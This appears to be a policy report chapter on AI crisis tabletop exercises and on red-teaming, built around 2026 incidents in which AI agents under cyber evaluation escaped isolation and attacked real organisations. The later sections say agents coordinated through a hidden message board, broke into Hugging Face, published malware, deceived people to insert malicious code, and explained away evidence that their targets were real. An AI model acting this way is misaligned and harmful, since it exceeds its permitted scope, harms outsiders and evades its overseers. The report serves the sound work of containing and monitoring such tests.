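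Organisers can also stop the clock. William Jones described a method, from decades of gaming at RAND, in which game time stopped while the teams deliberated and the control team then decided how far to move it forward. Robot Insurgency, the exercise Smith and colleagues report on, jumps a week between its two turns. Controlling time in this way lets players concentrate on important decisions, but it hides delays. A group can agree in ten minutes to disconnect a power company without learning that nobody could reach the company until the following afternoon.

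Injects can follow a fixed script or depend on what the players do. Of the papers that Vykopal and colleagues reviewed, eight explained the format well enough to classify, and seven of those used a prepared series of injects. In Robot Insurgency, too, the second turn was written in advance, so every group faced the same bad news. That makes the groups easier to compare, but the players cannot see whether their first decision would have helped, because the crisis gets worse whatever they choose. One of the reviewed papers argues that organisers tidy up problems too much while planning, and that players should bring their own unsolved problems and shape them during the exercise. This would suit a ministry whose staff already suspect where the plan is weak, although two sessions would then have little in common.

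RAND's players also receive a menu of options from their fictional staff. This saves time and helps people who have never had to respond to an AI agent. deLeon warned that a menu may make some options look more attractive than the organisers intended and discourage players from inventing others. If the ministry can spare another twenty minutes, it could ask for the players' own ideas before handing out the menu.

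Realism helps people take the crisis seriously. For an exercise at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, the Nuclear Threat Initiative used specially made videos from a production company that also helped shape the story (NTI 2025). In the scenario, an extremist group uses AI to engineer a virus that kills 60 million people (O'Prey and Teran, *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*). Levine feared that crisis games would inflate players' probability estimates, as scenario exercises later did for Tetlock's experts, and a good video could make that worse. Molander and colleagues noticed that the longer people spent on information warfare, the more hard problems they saw that had no solution. The exercise could not show whether the players had learned something true about the threat or had come to overestimate its probability, as Levine feared.

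RAND advances the technology in its scenarios and leaves almost everything else as it is today. Jones made a similar suggestion in 1964, which was to start a game from the day's newspapers and add only future equipment. Sometimes the research question also requires an implausible event. H. A. DeWeerd, another RAND scenario writer, accepted this but wanted the organisers to tell the players where they had sacrificed credibility. The players can then discuss the response instead of spending much of the session arguing that the event could not happen.

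The facilitator can spoil a well-designed exercise. Vykopal and colleagues mention research on facilitators' errors of commission and omission. A facilitator might hint that the hospitals should disconnect from the network (commission) or let the group discuss the press release for forty minutes (omission). Somebody else has to take notes, since the facilitator is busy. RAND's notetakers record the issues, capabilities and playbooks that players mention or imply. A playbook is a written plan for who does what, and with what authority, in a given kind of crisis. Recording implied needs catches problems that players discuss without naming, but it makes part of the result the notetaker's interpretation.

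Robot Insurgency gives organisers a reason to keep backcasting even when they have only two hours. Players in all four runs wanted to shut down infected machines, but the security and civil rights concerns in RAND's report came up in the two runs where players looked back and discussed how to build shutdown switches into ordinary products. People in the middle of a crisis may not ask who could abuse such a switch in normal times.

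When a plan already exists, a pre-mortem, a technique from the psychologist Gary Klein, is a quicker alternative to a tabletop exercise. Participants imagine that a year has passed and their plan has been a disaster, and each writes down what happened. It takes about 45 minutes and gives everyone permission to criticise the plan, but it doesn't show how they would divide up a decision under pressure.

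### Robot Insurgency, turn by turn

RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. The story was set in late 2025 or early 2026.

In the first turn, the players learn that a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power supplies. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. The players have to decide how to respond and how to prevent further attacks, but the intelligence agencies cannot tell them who was responsible.

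All four groups debated who was responsible, because their response depended on it. The players considered an attack by China an act of war, and wanted an assertive response to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players might want a broad international coalition that included China. If an AI agent was acting on its own, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agent spread further.

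These responses are largely incompatible. Suppose the president's advisers think there is a 60% chance that China is responsible and a 40% chance that a rogue agent is. There would then be a 40% chance that mobilising forces near Taiwan was a mistake, one that would antagonise the Chinese government when they needed its help. Waiting for better evidence is also risky, since more attacks may come. The players said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses and more disruptive precautions.

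They therefore looked for "no-regret" responses, measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They named stronger cyber defences for critical infrastructure and for military assets such as command and communications systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and plans for neutralising dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

These measures don't depend on who attacked, but officials could still regret some of them. If they isolate a data centre that turns out to be clean, they will have cut off its customers, perhaps including a hospital, for nothing. Stronger defences carry less of this risk, but nobody can install them across a country's infrastructure in the week between the two turns.

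The players had difficulty shutting down particular machines in the exercise. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable or whether the government could switch them off. They expected to need help from the machines' manufacturers and operators, some of them abroad. They had no list of infrastructure to protect first, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors, which is too broad to identify specific facilities to disconnect, such as a particular pumping station.

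The second turn takes place a week later. Investigators have confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have since spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. Nobody knows their goals, and they don't communicate.

All four groups wanted to attack the agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which would presumably also destroy electronics the country needed. All four considered cooperation with China vital and thought a private channel set up beforehand would help. They also asked for backup systems for essential services such as finance, food and health care. One group noted that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks officials would need for any plan that involved coordination.

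Players in the two groups that discussed how to advise the public disagreed about what people should do. Some thought civilians might have to help with something like civil defence, possibly by destroying dangerous machines. Others replied that vigilantes might destroy systems needed to end the crisis and make the damage worse. Both groups still wanted a plan for public messages, though they had not settled what to say.

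Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group was all current and former officials, while another had one official and eleven analysts, nine of them junior. When Smith and colleagues report that something came up in all four exercises, it came up in both of these groups. That could mean the need is obvious to anyone who thinks about the problem, or that the scenario led every group to the same answer.

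### What the scenario's authors built in

The design of RAND's exercise partly shaped its results. RAND withheld the attacker's identity, so players understandably wanted faster attribution. It made an AI agent responsible because it wanted to emphasise loss of control, and the agent's silence led players to ask for a better understanding of AI "psychology". The scenario also included the possibility of shutting down digital systems. The researchers set out to learn which capabilities and playbooks the players thought they lacked, which partly determined the form of the results.

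The players worked out for themselves what followed from these facts. They concluded that a response suited to a Chinese attack would obstruct the response to a rogue agent, and they disagreed about vigilantes, though the scenario required neither. These findings are more informative than the request for attribution, because another group could have reasoned differently.

A designer's idea can return as a recommendation, as happened in 1995. The organisers introduced the idea of a "minimum essential information infrastructure", the smallest set of systems, procedures and laws that would keep the country functioning during an attack. The players found it very attractive but were unsure how to achieve it, and Molander and colleagues recommended studying whether it was feasible. The players' approval is some evidence in its favour, but it doesn't show that they would have thought of it themselves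 or preferred it to an idea that nobody presented. The players in 2025 asked for something similar, backups for critical infrastructure. Smith and colleagues describe this request as arising in discussion, which makes it slightly better evidence of a need.

Levine also worried that people would read the results of a game as confirmed policy conclusions. For example, readers could take "participants in all exercises identified a need for rapid attribution" as an established finding, when it reports the opinion of people who had just spent two hours in a simulated crisis that rapid attribution would have made easier.

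### Other exercises on AI

In 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran the first two US federal tabletop exercises on AI, with companies, other federal agencies and international partners. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the exercises covered how companies respond to an incident involving an AI system, and what information government and industry should share with each other. In the second exercise, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tested a draft playbook for working together. Participants had a narrower task than RAND's players, and one closer to what they would do at work.

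Research organisations ran many of the American exercises that followed, often with current or former officials as players. *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes an April 2025 simulation that began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier developer. The simulation later added signs of foreign interference and a possible Chinese discovery of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Participants played American agencies such as the CIA and the State Department, as well as foreign governments, so they faced conflicting priorities that a single committee might have settled quietly.

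*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a RAND scenario with no attack, in which China announces a $200 billion programme to build AGI within twelve months. In the second turn, an American company claims to have already built AGI and asks the government for support. The players had to judge whether either claim was credible.

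*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes RAND's largest published series of exercises on a single scenario, with ten runs and 119 participants, including senior government officials and subject experts. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, causing a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

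RAND Europe, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila together developed three sessions that took the format to Germany, the Netherlands and France. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were carrying out large-scale cyberattacks with FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer the government had publicly backed and funded. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. Any influence the cabinet had over FlowGPT's developer was then of little use, because the criminals could switch models.

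RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven two-hour games held between June 2025 and April 2026. The players included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers. In the scenario, China runs a coordinated information campaign that exploits Americans' anger about job losses and unsafe AI, then physically attacks AI infrastructure.

RAND has also combined the results of 26 games on five further scenarios, an average of about five games per scenario, played between June 2025 and February 2026. The scenarios include Cyber Surprise, Remote Control and two about energy, one set in Europe and one on the Korean peninsula. RAND intends the results to help policymakers prepare for a period in which technical control over AI, economic stability and public acceptance of institutions might all collapse. A need that appears both in a scenario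 about Korean energy and in one about loss of control is less likely to come from a detail of either story, although the same organisers wrote both and asked players similar questions.

The following table separates the premises that the authors supplied from some of what players made of them.

| Exercise | Written into the scenario | What players made of it |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | An attack without a known culprit, later traced to an AI agent | The best responses to different culprits conflict |
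| Two Moonshots | Claims about AGI from China and from an American company | Recommendations depended on whether players feared China or unsafe AI more |
| Viral Uplift | An accidental pandemic and a race for similar weapons | The most important need was better disease surveillance and early warning |
| European sessions | Criminals misuse a model that the government has backed | Officials spent time debating whether this was a national crisis |
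| Societal Warfare | A Chinese campaign that turns into physical attacks | State and local officials may have to respond first, without clear contact with federal agencies |

The result of Viral Uplift is useful even to a government that doubts the premise, since better disease surveillance also helps against natural outbreaks. But the scenario favoured that result, because once a virus has escaped, early detection matters and restricting the model that designed it cannot help the people already infected. The players also argued about whether a government should restrict AI models or concentrate on the particular groups that might misuse them, and they might have spent longer on this if the scenario had stopped before the virus was released.

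In Two Moonshots, players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or slow down China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China. The exercise revealed these differences without resolving them, which was the original purpose of the Day After format. A president's adviser might well want to know in advance how colleagues will disagree.

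RAND reports in Societal Warfare that players found hostile messages succeeded because people already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing. This finding needs more caution because RAND had written those grievances into the scenario, and no real members of the public read the messages. Surveys and experiments could test whether distrust has this effect.

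### Attribution and crisis thresholds

Attribution came up repeatedly. In Societal Warfare, players had trouble telling protest, foreign influence, computer intrusion and physical attack apart quickly enough to choose a response. Players in 1995 could not be sure of telling an attack from an accident or from hackers looking for excitement. In the European sessions, by contrast, the officials knew that criminals were using FlowGPT, and attribution was not one of the main issues they discussed. The importance of attribution therefore seems to depend on the scenario. A government needs to know who attacked if it is considering retaliation or an alliance, but it can warn hospitals and repair software without knowing.

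Criminals attack organisations every week, and the European officials had no agreed point at which more numerous or faster attacks would become a national crisis. If three hospitals usually suffer an attack in a month and nine suffer one this month, a minister needs to know whether nine meets an agreed threshold for calling the cabinet together. Shamir and colleagues report that, without clear triggers, participants debated what they were facing when they could have been responding to it. Participants also had no baseline assessment of how exposed their own infrastructure was, so they could not decide what to protect first.

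The word "threshold" had another meaning in Viral Uplift, where players discussed how serious an act would have to be before the United States should escalate or threaten retaliation. A government has good reason to set the cabinet's threshold in advance and tell every agency what it is, but it may prefer to keep its threshold for retaliation vague, because an enemy who knows it can stay just below it.

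Players' views on shutting systems down also seem to have changed. In 1995 players broadly agreed that shutting down an entire infrastructure would not be an effective defence, and some doubted that it was possible. In 2025 all four Robot Insurgency groups wanted to shut down infected machines, although they shared the doubts about feasibility. Much of this change comes from the scenarios. A self-driving car under hostile control can kill people in the street, so there is more reason to switch it off than a telephone network that the army needs. The 2025 players also wanted to shut down only the most dangerous machines, and the 1995 objection applies less to a limited shutdown.

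### Relying on the developer

In the European sessions, officials had no reliable way to assess FlowGPT themselves. They depended on the developer's voluntary account of its risks, which might be biased, and on whatever else the company chose to share. They also found it hard to act against a state-funded company, because doing so meant admitting a failure and damaging a national asset. The scenario was designed to create this conflict, but the conflict is plausible because many governments want a successful AI company of their own.

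The players in Two Moonshots had to assess a company's claim to have built AGI, so the scenario again made verification necessary. Robot Insurgency offers better evidence because no developer in it makes claims. Its players still concluded that the government would need to analyse AI models quickly and might need help from AI companies, which have most of the expertise. They added that much of the information about how the agents were behaving could come only from the owners of affected networks.

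Shamir and colleagues report two ways to reduce this dependence. A government can build its own capacity to test models, and it can use public funding and purchasing as leverage to obtain more information. Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, also recommend bringing more AI experts into government and giving them more access. The leverage works only on a developer that wants the money. It would have little effect on the foreign company in the ministry's open-weight scenario, but the government's own experts can download and test that company's model without permission once the weights are published.

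The European officials also found that governments helped more by giving specific instructions to the organisations most at risk than by issuing a general warning or saying nothing. A hospital, for example, can act on a message that names the software to disconnect. The officials were less sure how much to tell other countries, because information that helps many potential victims may also reach an adversary.

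### Missing plans

Players in nearly every exercise asked for plans. In Robot Insurgency, they wanted one for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, and thought the United States had not done the necessary work. They also asked for playbooks on international cooperation, on continuing to develop AI for cyber defence during an attack, and on rules of engagement for an opponent that exists mainly in computer networks. After the Institute for Security and Technology's simulation, Peter Huang, a participant, said "there is nothing in place—no plan, no manual". It also seemed impossible to him to write a plan that covered every threat.

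This doesn't prove that no plans exist. Two thirds of the Robot Insurgency players were analysts, who might not know what plans a department had on file, and the scenario didn't give anyone a plan. Former officials may remember plans that have since changed. But a plan is of little use if the current officials responsible for a crisis don't know about it. A ministry can check whether its officials know of one by asking its players, before the first turn, to bring the plan they would use.

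The ministry can then test that plan, as CISA did with its draft playbook. RAND proposes something similar for later runs of Robot Insurgency, in which players might criticise playbooks they are given, or receive a capability such as rapid attribution to see whether it helps. If the players learned within an hour that a rogue agent was responsible but still could not agree on which data centres to isolate, the ministry would have a reason to work on that decision before paying for a faster way to identify attackers.

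## Red-teaming models and organisations

RAND's games assumed that an AI model could do what the scenario described. A facilitator also told players about each attack, so the games could not show whether anyone would have noticed it. Red-teaming a model can test whether it has the assumed capabilities, and red-teaming an organisation can show whether its staff would notice an attack and respond.

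### Testing a model

Testers write tasks for the steps in a threat model that attackers would find difficult. If a gang can already buy stolen passwords cheaply, it hardly matters whether an AI model can guess passwords.

Experts write the tasks and mark the results. Their judgement matters especially in biology, where a model's instructions can read well and still contain a mistake that only someone who has done the work would spot. A tester without that experience might report a dangerous ability that the model lacks. Experts can also get better answers from a model than amateurs can, because they notice its mistakes and ask again.

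The testers run the tasks with the developer's safeguards off, to learn what someone who stole the model's weights could do, and again with them on, to learn what a customer could do. The results can differ greatly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models' tendency to compromise computer infrastructure during one cyber test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software.

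Finally, the testers compare the results with what people can do without the model. The difference is called uplift. If 60% of people complete a task with the model's help and 55% complete it with a search engine, the uplift is five percentage points, although the 60% might look alarming by itself. For a gang that already employs good hackers, it might be more useful to measure how many hours the model saves.

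### Simulated network attacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which its *Incident Report* describes as controlled, simulated networks that mimic real systems. In March 2026 AISI published *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. One range imitated a company's network, and an attacker had to complete 32 steps to take it over. Each model had a budget of 10 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. GPT-4o, from 2024, averaged 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, averaged 9.8. The best single run, which had a larger budget, completed 22 steps.

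In April AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. March's best run was surpassed within weeks, so it was not a reliable ceiling. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million also improved performance by up to 59%, and an attacker needs more money to do that but no extra skill.

The range could also make a model look more dangerous than it is. No defenders were watching for an intruder, and models were not penalised for setting off alerts. A model that finishes all 32 steps on the range might lose its access at step four in a bank with a good security team. The results therefore apply more to poorly defended networks, which may include many hospitals, than to well-defended ones.

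### Novices in a biology laboratory

A randomised trial can measure uplift directly. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices a set of five laboratory tasks that stood in for the work of producing a virus. The trial ran between June and August 2025. About half the participants could use AI models as well as the internet, and the others had only the internet.

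The study's primary outcome, chosen in advance, was the share of people who completed the whole workflow, and it did not differ significantly between the groups. Four of the 77 people in the AI group completed the workflow (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

With so few completions, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from nine percentage points lower with AI to six points higher, so AI could have nearly doubled the completion rate or reduced it substantially. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including cell culture, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the internet group. None of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers later pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74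 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

The trial is somewhat reassuring for a health ministry, because the models of mid-2025 did not make many novices competent at virology over a summer. But the attacker in the interior ministry's biological scenario has some laboratory training and spends months working with a newer model, and the trial tested none of those conditions.

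### Why finding nothing proves little

When a model completes a task, it has at least that much ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls this a lower bound. A failed test doesn't establish an upper bound, because the testers may have prompted the model badly, set too small a budget or stopped too soon.

Suppose a model succeeds at an attack in 2% of independent attempts. Testers who try 30 times have about a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) of seeing no success, and might well report that they found nothing. A thief who makes 200 attempts has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰) of at least one success. The testers would need about 150 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Outside evaluators often have limited access and little time, which makes such misses more likely.

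Testers can also fail to think of the situation that would expose a problem. In September 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release tests had not revealed the behaviour that led its models to attack real organisations. It had never tried a cyber exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. When Anthropic later built one, Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in about 80% of runs.

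A report that testers found no dangerous ability is weak evidence unless it also describes what they tried. A ministry should ask how many attempts the testers made, what budget they had, whether the safeguards were off, and which attackers they had in mind.

### Testing an organisation

The organisation's red team gets written permission from someone senior, agrees what it may not touch, and attacks without warning most of the staff. A few staff know about the test so that they can stop it or tell the police that the intruder is an employee. To simulate the theft of a model, the testers might try to copy a decoy file as large as the real weights. They record when the copying began, when somebody noticed, when that person reached someone with authority to act, and when the copying stopped.

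Each interval can reveal a different weakness. If copying a file takes six hours, a security engineer who notices after four has two hours to stop it. The company loses the file if she needs three hours to find an executive who will cut the connection. A better alarm would help, and so would letting her cut the connection herself.

CISA's red team attacked a large critical infrastructure operator in 2022 at the operator's request. The agency reported the following year that the organisation had mature defences but did not detect the testers, even when they deliberately tried to provoke a response.

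A red team's failure to break into an organisation is only mildly reassuring. Testers have a few weeks and must obey the law, so they can't threaten an engineer's family. They can attack only systems whose owners agree, so a test may leave out a cloud provider or an outside evaluator with access to the same model. Staff who have been through several tests may also assume that the next intruder is another tester.

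Real attacks can reveal some of what a test leaves out. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for public models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers tried to breach its systems in other ways, including a failed attempt to access internal data. METR believed no sensitive information had leaked, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

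### The break-in at Hugging Face

In 2026 several organisations discovered that their tests had led to attacks on outsiders. They had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. This is normal practice, but it was one reason the tests were dangerous.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and, in most cases, away from each other. In May, agents in earlier training runs began leaving each other messages on a shared internal service. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this late that month.

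According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents' activity knocked out the shared service late on 4 July. Staff took it offline the next day, fixed the flaws they had found, and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. The agents were on the internet again by 8 July.

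Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems, ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity only on 19 July. OpenAI connected this activity to Hugging Face the next day, told the company, and publicly disclosed its own role on 21 July.

OpenAI took eight days to detect the attack on Hugging Face, but its first security alert had come two weeks before it. An organisational red team that measured only time to detection would have given OpenAI a fairly good mark for 27 June. The failure came afterwards, when responders saw what the agents were doing and let them continue. In July the response leaders didn't know what the message board meant, and they mainly repaired software.

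An independent review covered only part of this. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI asked them to look only at the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The decision of 27 June fell outside that period, and OpenAI says it is still reviewing its own response.

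OpenAI has since moved more workloads into isolated environments and paused some training. It now requires automated monitoring of models' written reasoning in every test or reinforcement-learning run that gives tools to a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved these monitors with hindsight, and they may do worse on a different kind of incident.

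### Anthropic finds four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to begin searching its own records on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were attempting exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

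In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company that shared its name with the exercise's fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. In the third, an internal research model eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped.

Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. By the time it published its account on 30 July, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In a letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office wrote that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic's account is consistent with this, since the company started looking only after another developer's disclosure.

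Anthropic's first search missed some runs with internet access, including an attack in January by an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic discovered this in August while collecting records for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. METR's own first scan had found no sign of agents hacking outsiders during its evaluations, but Anthropic's experience is a reason to wait for the fuller review METR promised.

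Anthropic also changed its explanation. On 30 July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning how reliably the models act as intended. By September, Anthropic thought Mythos 5 had discounted strong evidence that it was on the real internet. Even the research model may have stopped only by luck, because it kept attacking in most reruns. In July, Anthropic had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

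### The UK institute and other cases

AISI's incident happened on a cyber range of the kind described above. AISI was comparing two ranges and had given the agents internet access so they could download tools. When it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it had listed the ability to persuade or deceive people among the things it would test for, but it did not anticipate that agents would use internet access to target real people.

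AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took between 25 and 28 July, in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent deceived people to try to get malicious code into a real open-source project. A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The institute's security team noticed unusual network traffic on the morning of 28 July. Staff started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. They notified GitHub, which hosted the project, before publishing an account on 4 August. AISI still criticised itself for not monitoring the test as it ran, since the traffic alert came up to three days after the behaviour began.

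| Incident | Attack on outsiders began | Testers noticed | Approximate delay | Outsiders told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July | 8 days | 20 July |
| Anthropic, first three found | April (earliest) | 23–24 July | 3 months | From 27 July |
| Anthropic, fourth found | January | August | 7 months | By 9 September |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days | By 4 August |

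The delays are not a fair way to rank the organisations, because AISI and OpenAI were watching tests that were still running or had just finished, while Anthropic was searching old records. A developer that had never searched would have no results to include in the table.

Meta and Google also reported cases. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* mentions the case involving Meta's Muse Spark among incidents that exposed weak testing environments and access controls.

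### NORAD's false alarm

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, falsely showed a massive Soviet missile strike because test scenario data had got into the live warning system. Fighter aircraft took off, but officers checked the satellites and radars directly and concluded within minutes that there was no attack. The US General Accounting Office reviewed the episode in *NORAD's Missile Warning System: What Went Wrong?* (1981). NORAD later built a separate facility so that it would no longer have to run tests on the live system.

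NORAD's officers briefly mistook a fictional attack for a real one, whereas in 2026 Anthropic's models believed, or claimed to believe, that real companies were fictional. In both cases, the test was connected to the real world in a way that somebody had not intended or understood.

NORAD's officers recovered because they checked sensors that the test data had not reached and believed the readings. Mythos 5 could also find evidence of where it was, but it kept explaining the evidence away. Checking an independent source therefore protects outsiders only if the person or model doing the checking acts on the result. When a model is being tested, the people running the test need to do the checking themselves.

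### Isolating the test

The test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves, as AISI (2026) put it in October. OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment that OpenAI had tried to seal, Anthropic mistakenly believed its environment was sealed, and AISI had deliberately opened its own. No single precaution would have dealt with all three cases.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what the company now asks of outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the test environment should have no internet access, and staff should verify this before every evaluation. They should also ask the model to look for a way out, and tell it to stop and report if it succeeds. This test should be closely supervised by humans and ideally run inside a second sealed environment. Verification would probably have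 caught Anthropic's open connection, and the escape test might have caught OpenAI's flaws. However, agents that fail to escape in ten supervised attempts may still escape in ten thousand runs.

Isolation makes tests less realistic, because real attackers can download tools and read documentation. Testers can copy the material they expect a model to need into the sealed environment, but any service that delivers it becomes part of the boundary and needs the same scrutiny as the rest of it. AISI still allows internet access, but now requires staff to justify it each time and is building controls that limit where the agents can go.

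Monitoring is the second barrier, and it should cover what a model does as well as what it writes. Anthropic found that its new monitors for blocking actions during a run reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. Monitors that read models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's argument that everything was simulated persuaded them too. AISI's alert came from network traffic, which contained no such argument.

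### Labelling what is fictional

In an exercise for people, organisers can begin every message with "EXERCISE" and agree on a phrase that means a message is real. A hospital manager who sees a forwarded email about an attack may then be able to tell whether to switch anything off. Screenshots and data files need the label too, because NORAD's scenario data reached people who didn't know where it had come from. Organisers also have to check that invented company names, web addresses and telephone numbers aren't already in use.

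The wording matters for AI agents in another way. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access. This was false, and it gave them a reason to treat real systems as simulated. Anthropic now recommends giving an instruction instead, such as "You should not access the internet", along with a list of permitted targets and actions. An instruction still applies if the environment turns out to have internet access.

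Clear labels don't make containment unnecessary, though. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reconstructed AISI's incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other developers' models behaved similarly, but the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions that it may be in a simulation. Otherwise, a model could excuse almost any action by writing that the situation wasn't real.

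### Stopping a run

Testers should first make sure that the agent can end a task itself. During Anthropic's January incident, the model accidentally made its task impossible and tried eight times to exit, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. It had no way to exit and went on to attack a real organisation. In the OpenAI case, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Before starting, testers should confirm that each task has a solution within the rules, and give the agent a way to report that it has found none.

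Staff also need authority to stop the run without proving that something terrible is happening. Suppose a day's pause costs $100,000 and an intrusion would cost $20 million. If pausing would prevent an intrusion, it is worth the cost whenever the chance of an intrusion is above 0.5%. An engineer who gets an alert at two in the morning can't estimate a chance that small, so the organisation should decide the default response beforehand.

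OpenAI has now done this for its most severe alerts. Responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule had covered the 27 June alert, responders would have had to stop the run, because they had confirmed that the activity was real. Thirty minutes may still be too long for agents that can act in seconds, and OpenAI says it eventually wants severe problems to trigger a fully automatic shutdown.

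Restarting evaluations after a security incident should have its own rule. OpenAI resumed its evaluations two days after taking the compromised service offline, and the agents were back on the internet a day later. Whoever approves a restart should be able to explain both which flaw the model used and why it behaved as it did, since an agent that keeps trying may find another flaw. OpenAI is writing clearer rules on who can approve a restart.

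### Notifying outsiders

An organisation that tests dangerous abilities should know before it starts whom it would call if an incident occurs. These contacts might include the companies that host its systems, the national cyber agency, the model's developer and the operators of places where agents are most likely to turn up, such as public code repositories. After identifying all three incidents, Anthropic took three days, including a weekend, to notify the affected organisations, and it was still trying to reach one of them on 30 July.

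The first message to a victim can be short. The victim needs to know which systems an agent reached, when, and which passwords to change, and can act on that before anyone understands why the model did it. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace exposed credentials while it was still working out how its agents were involved. Anthropic's explanation might have been more accurate if it had come later. When testers aren't sure whether an intrusion happened, a mistaken warning would take the recipient some hours to check, but silence may leave an intruder's access open for months.

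Other testers also need to hear about an incident, because they may have made the same mistake. Anthropic's April incident had gone unnoticed for three months, and the company found it within three days of OpenAI's public disclosure.

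## Turning findings into plans, capabilities and triggers

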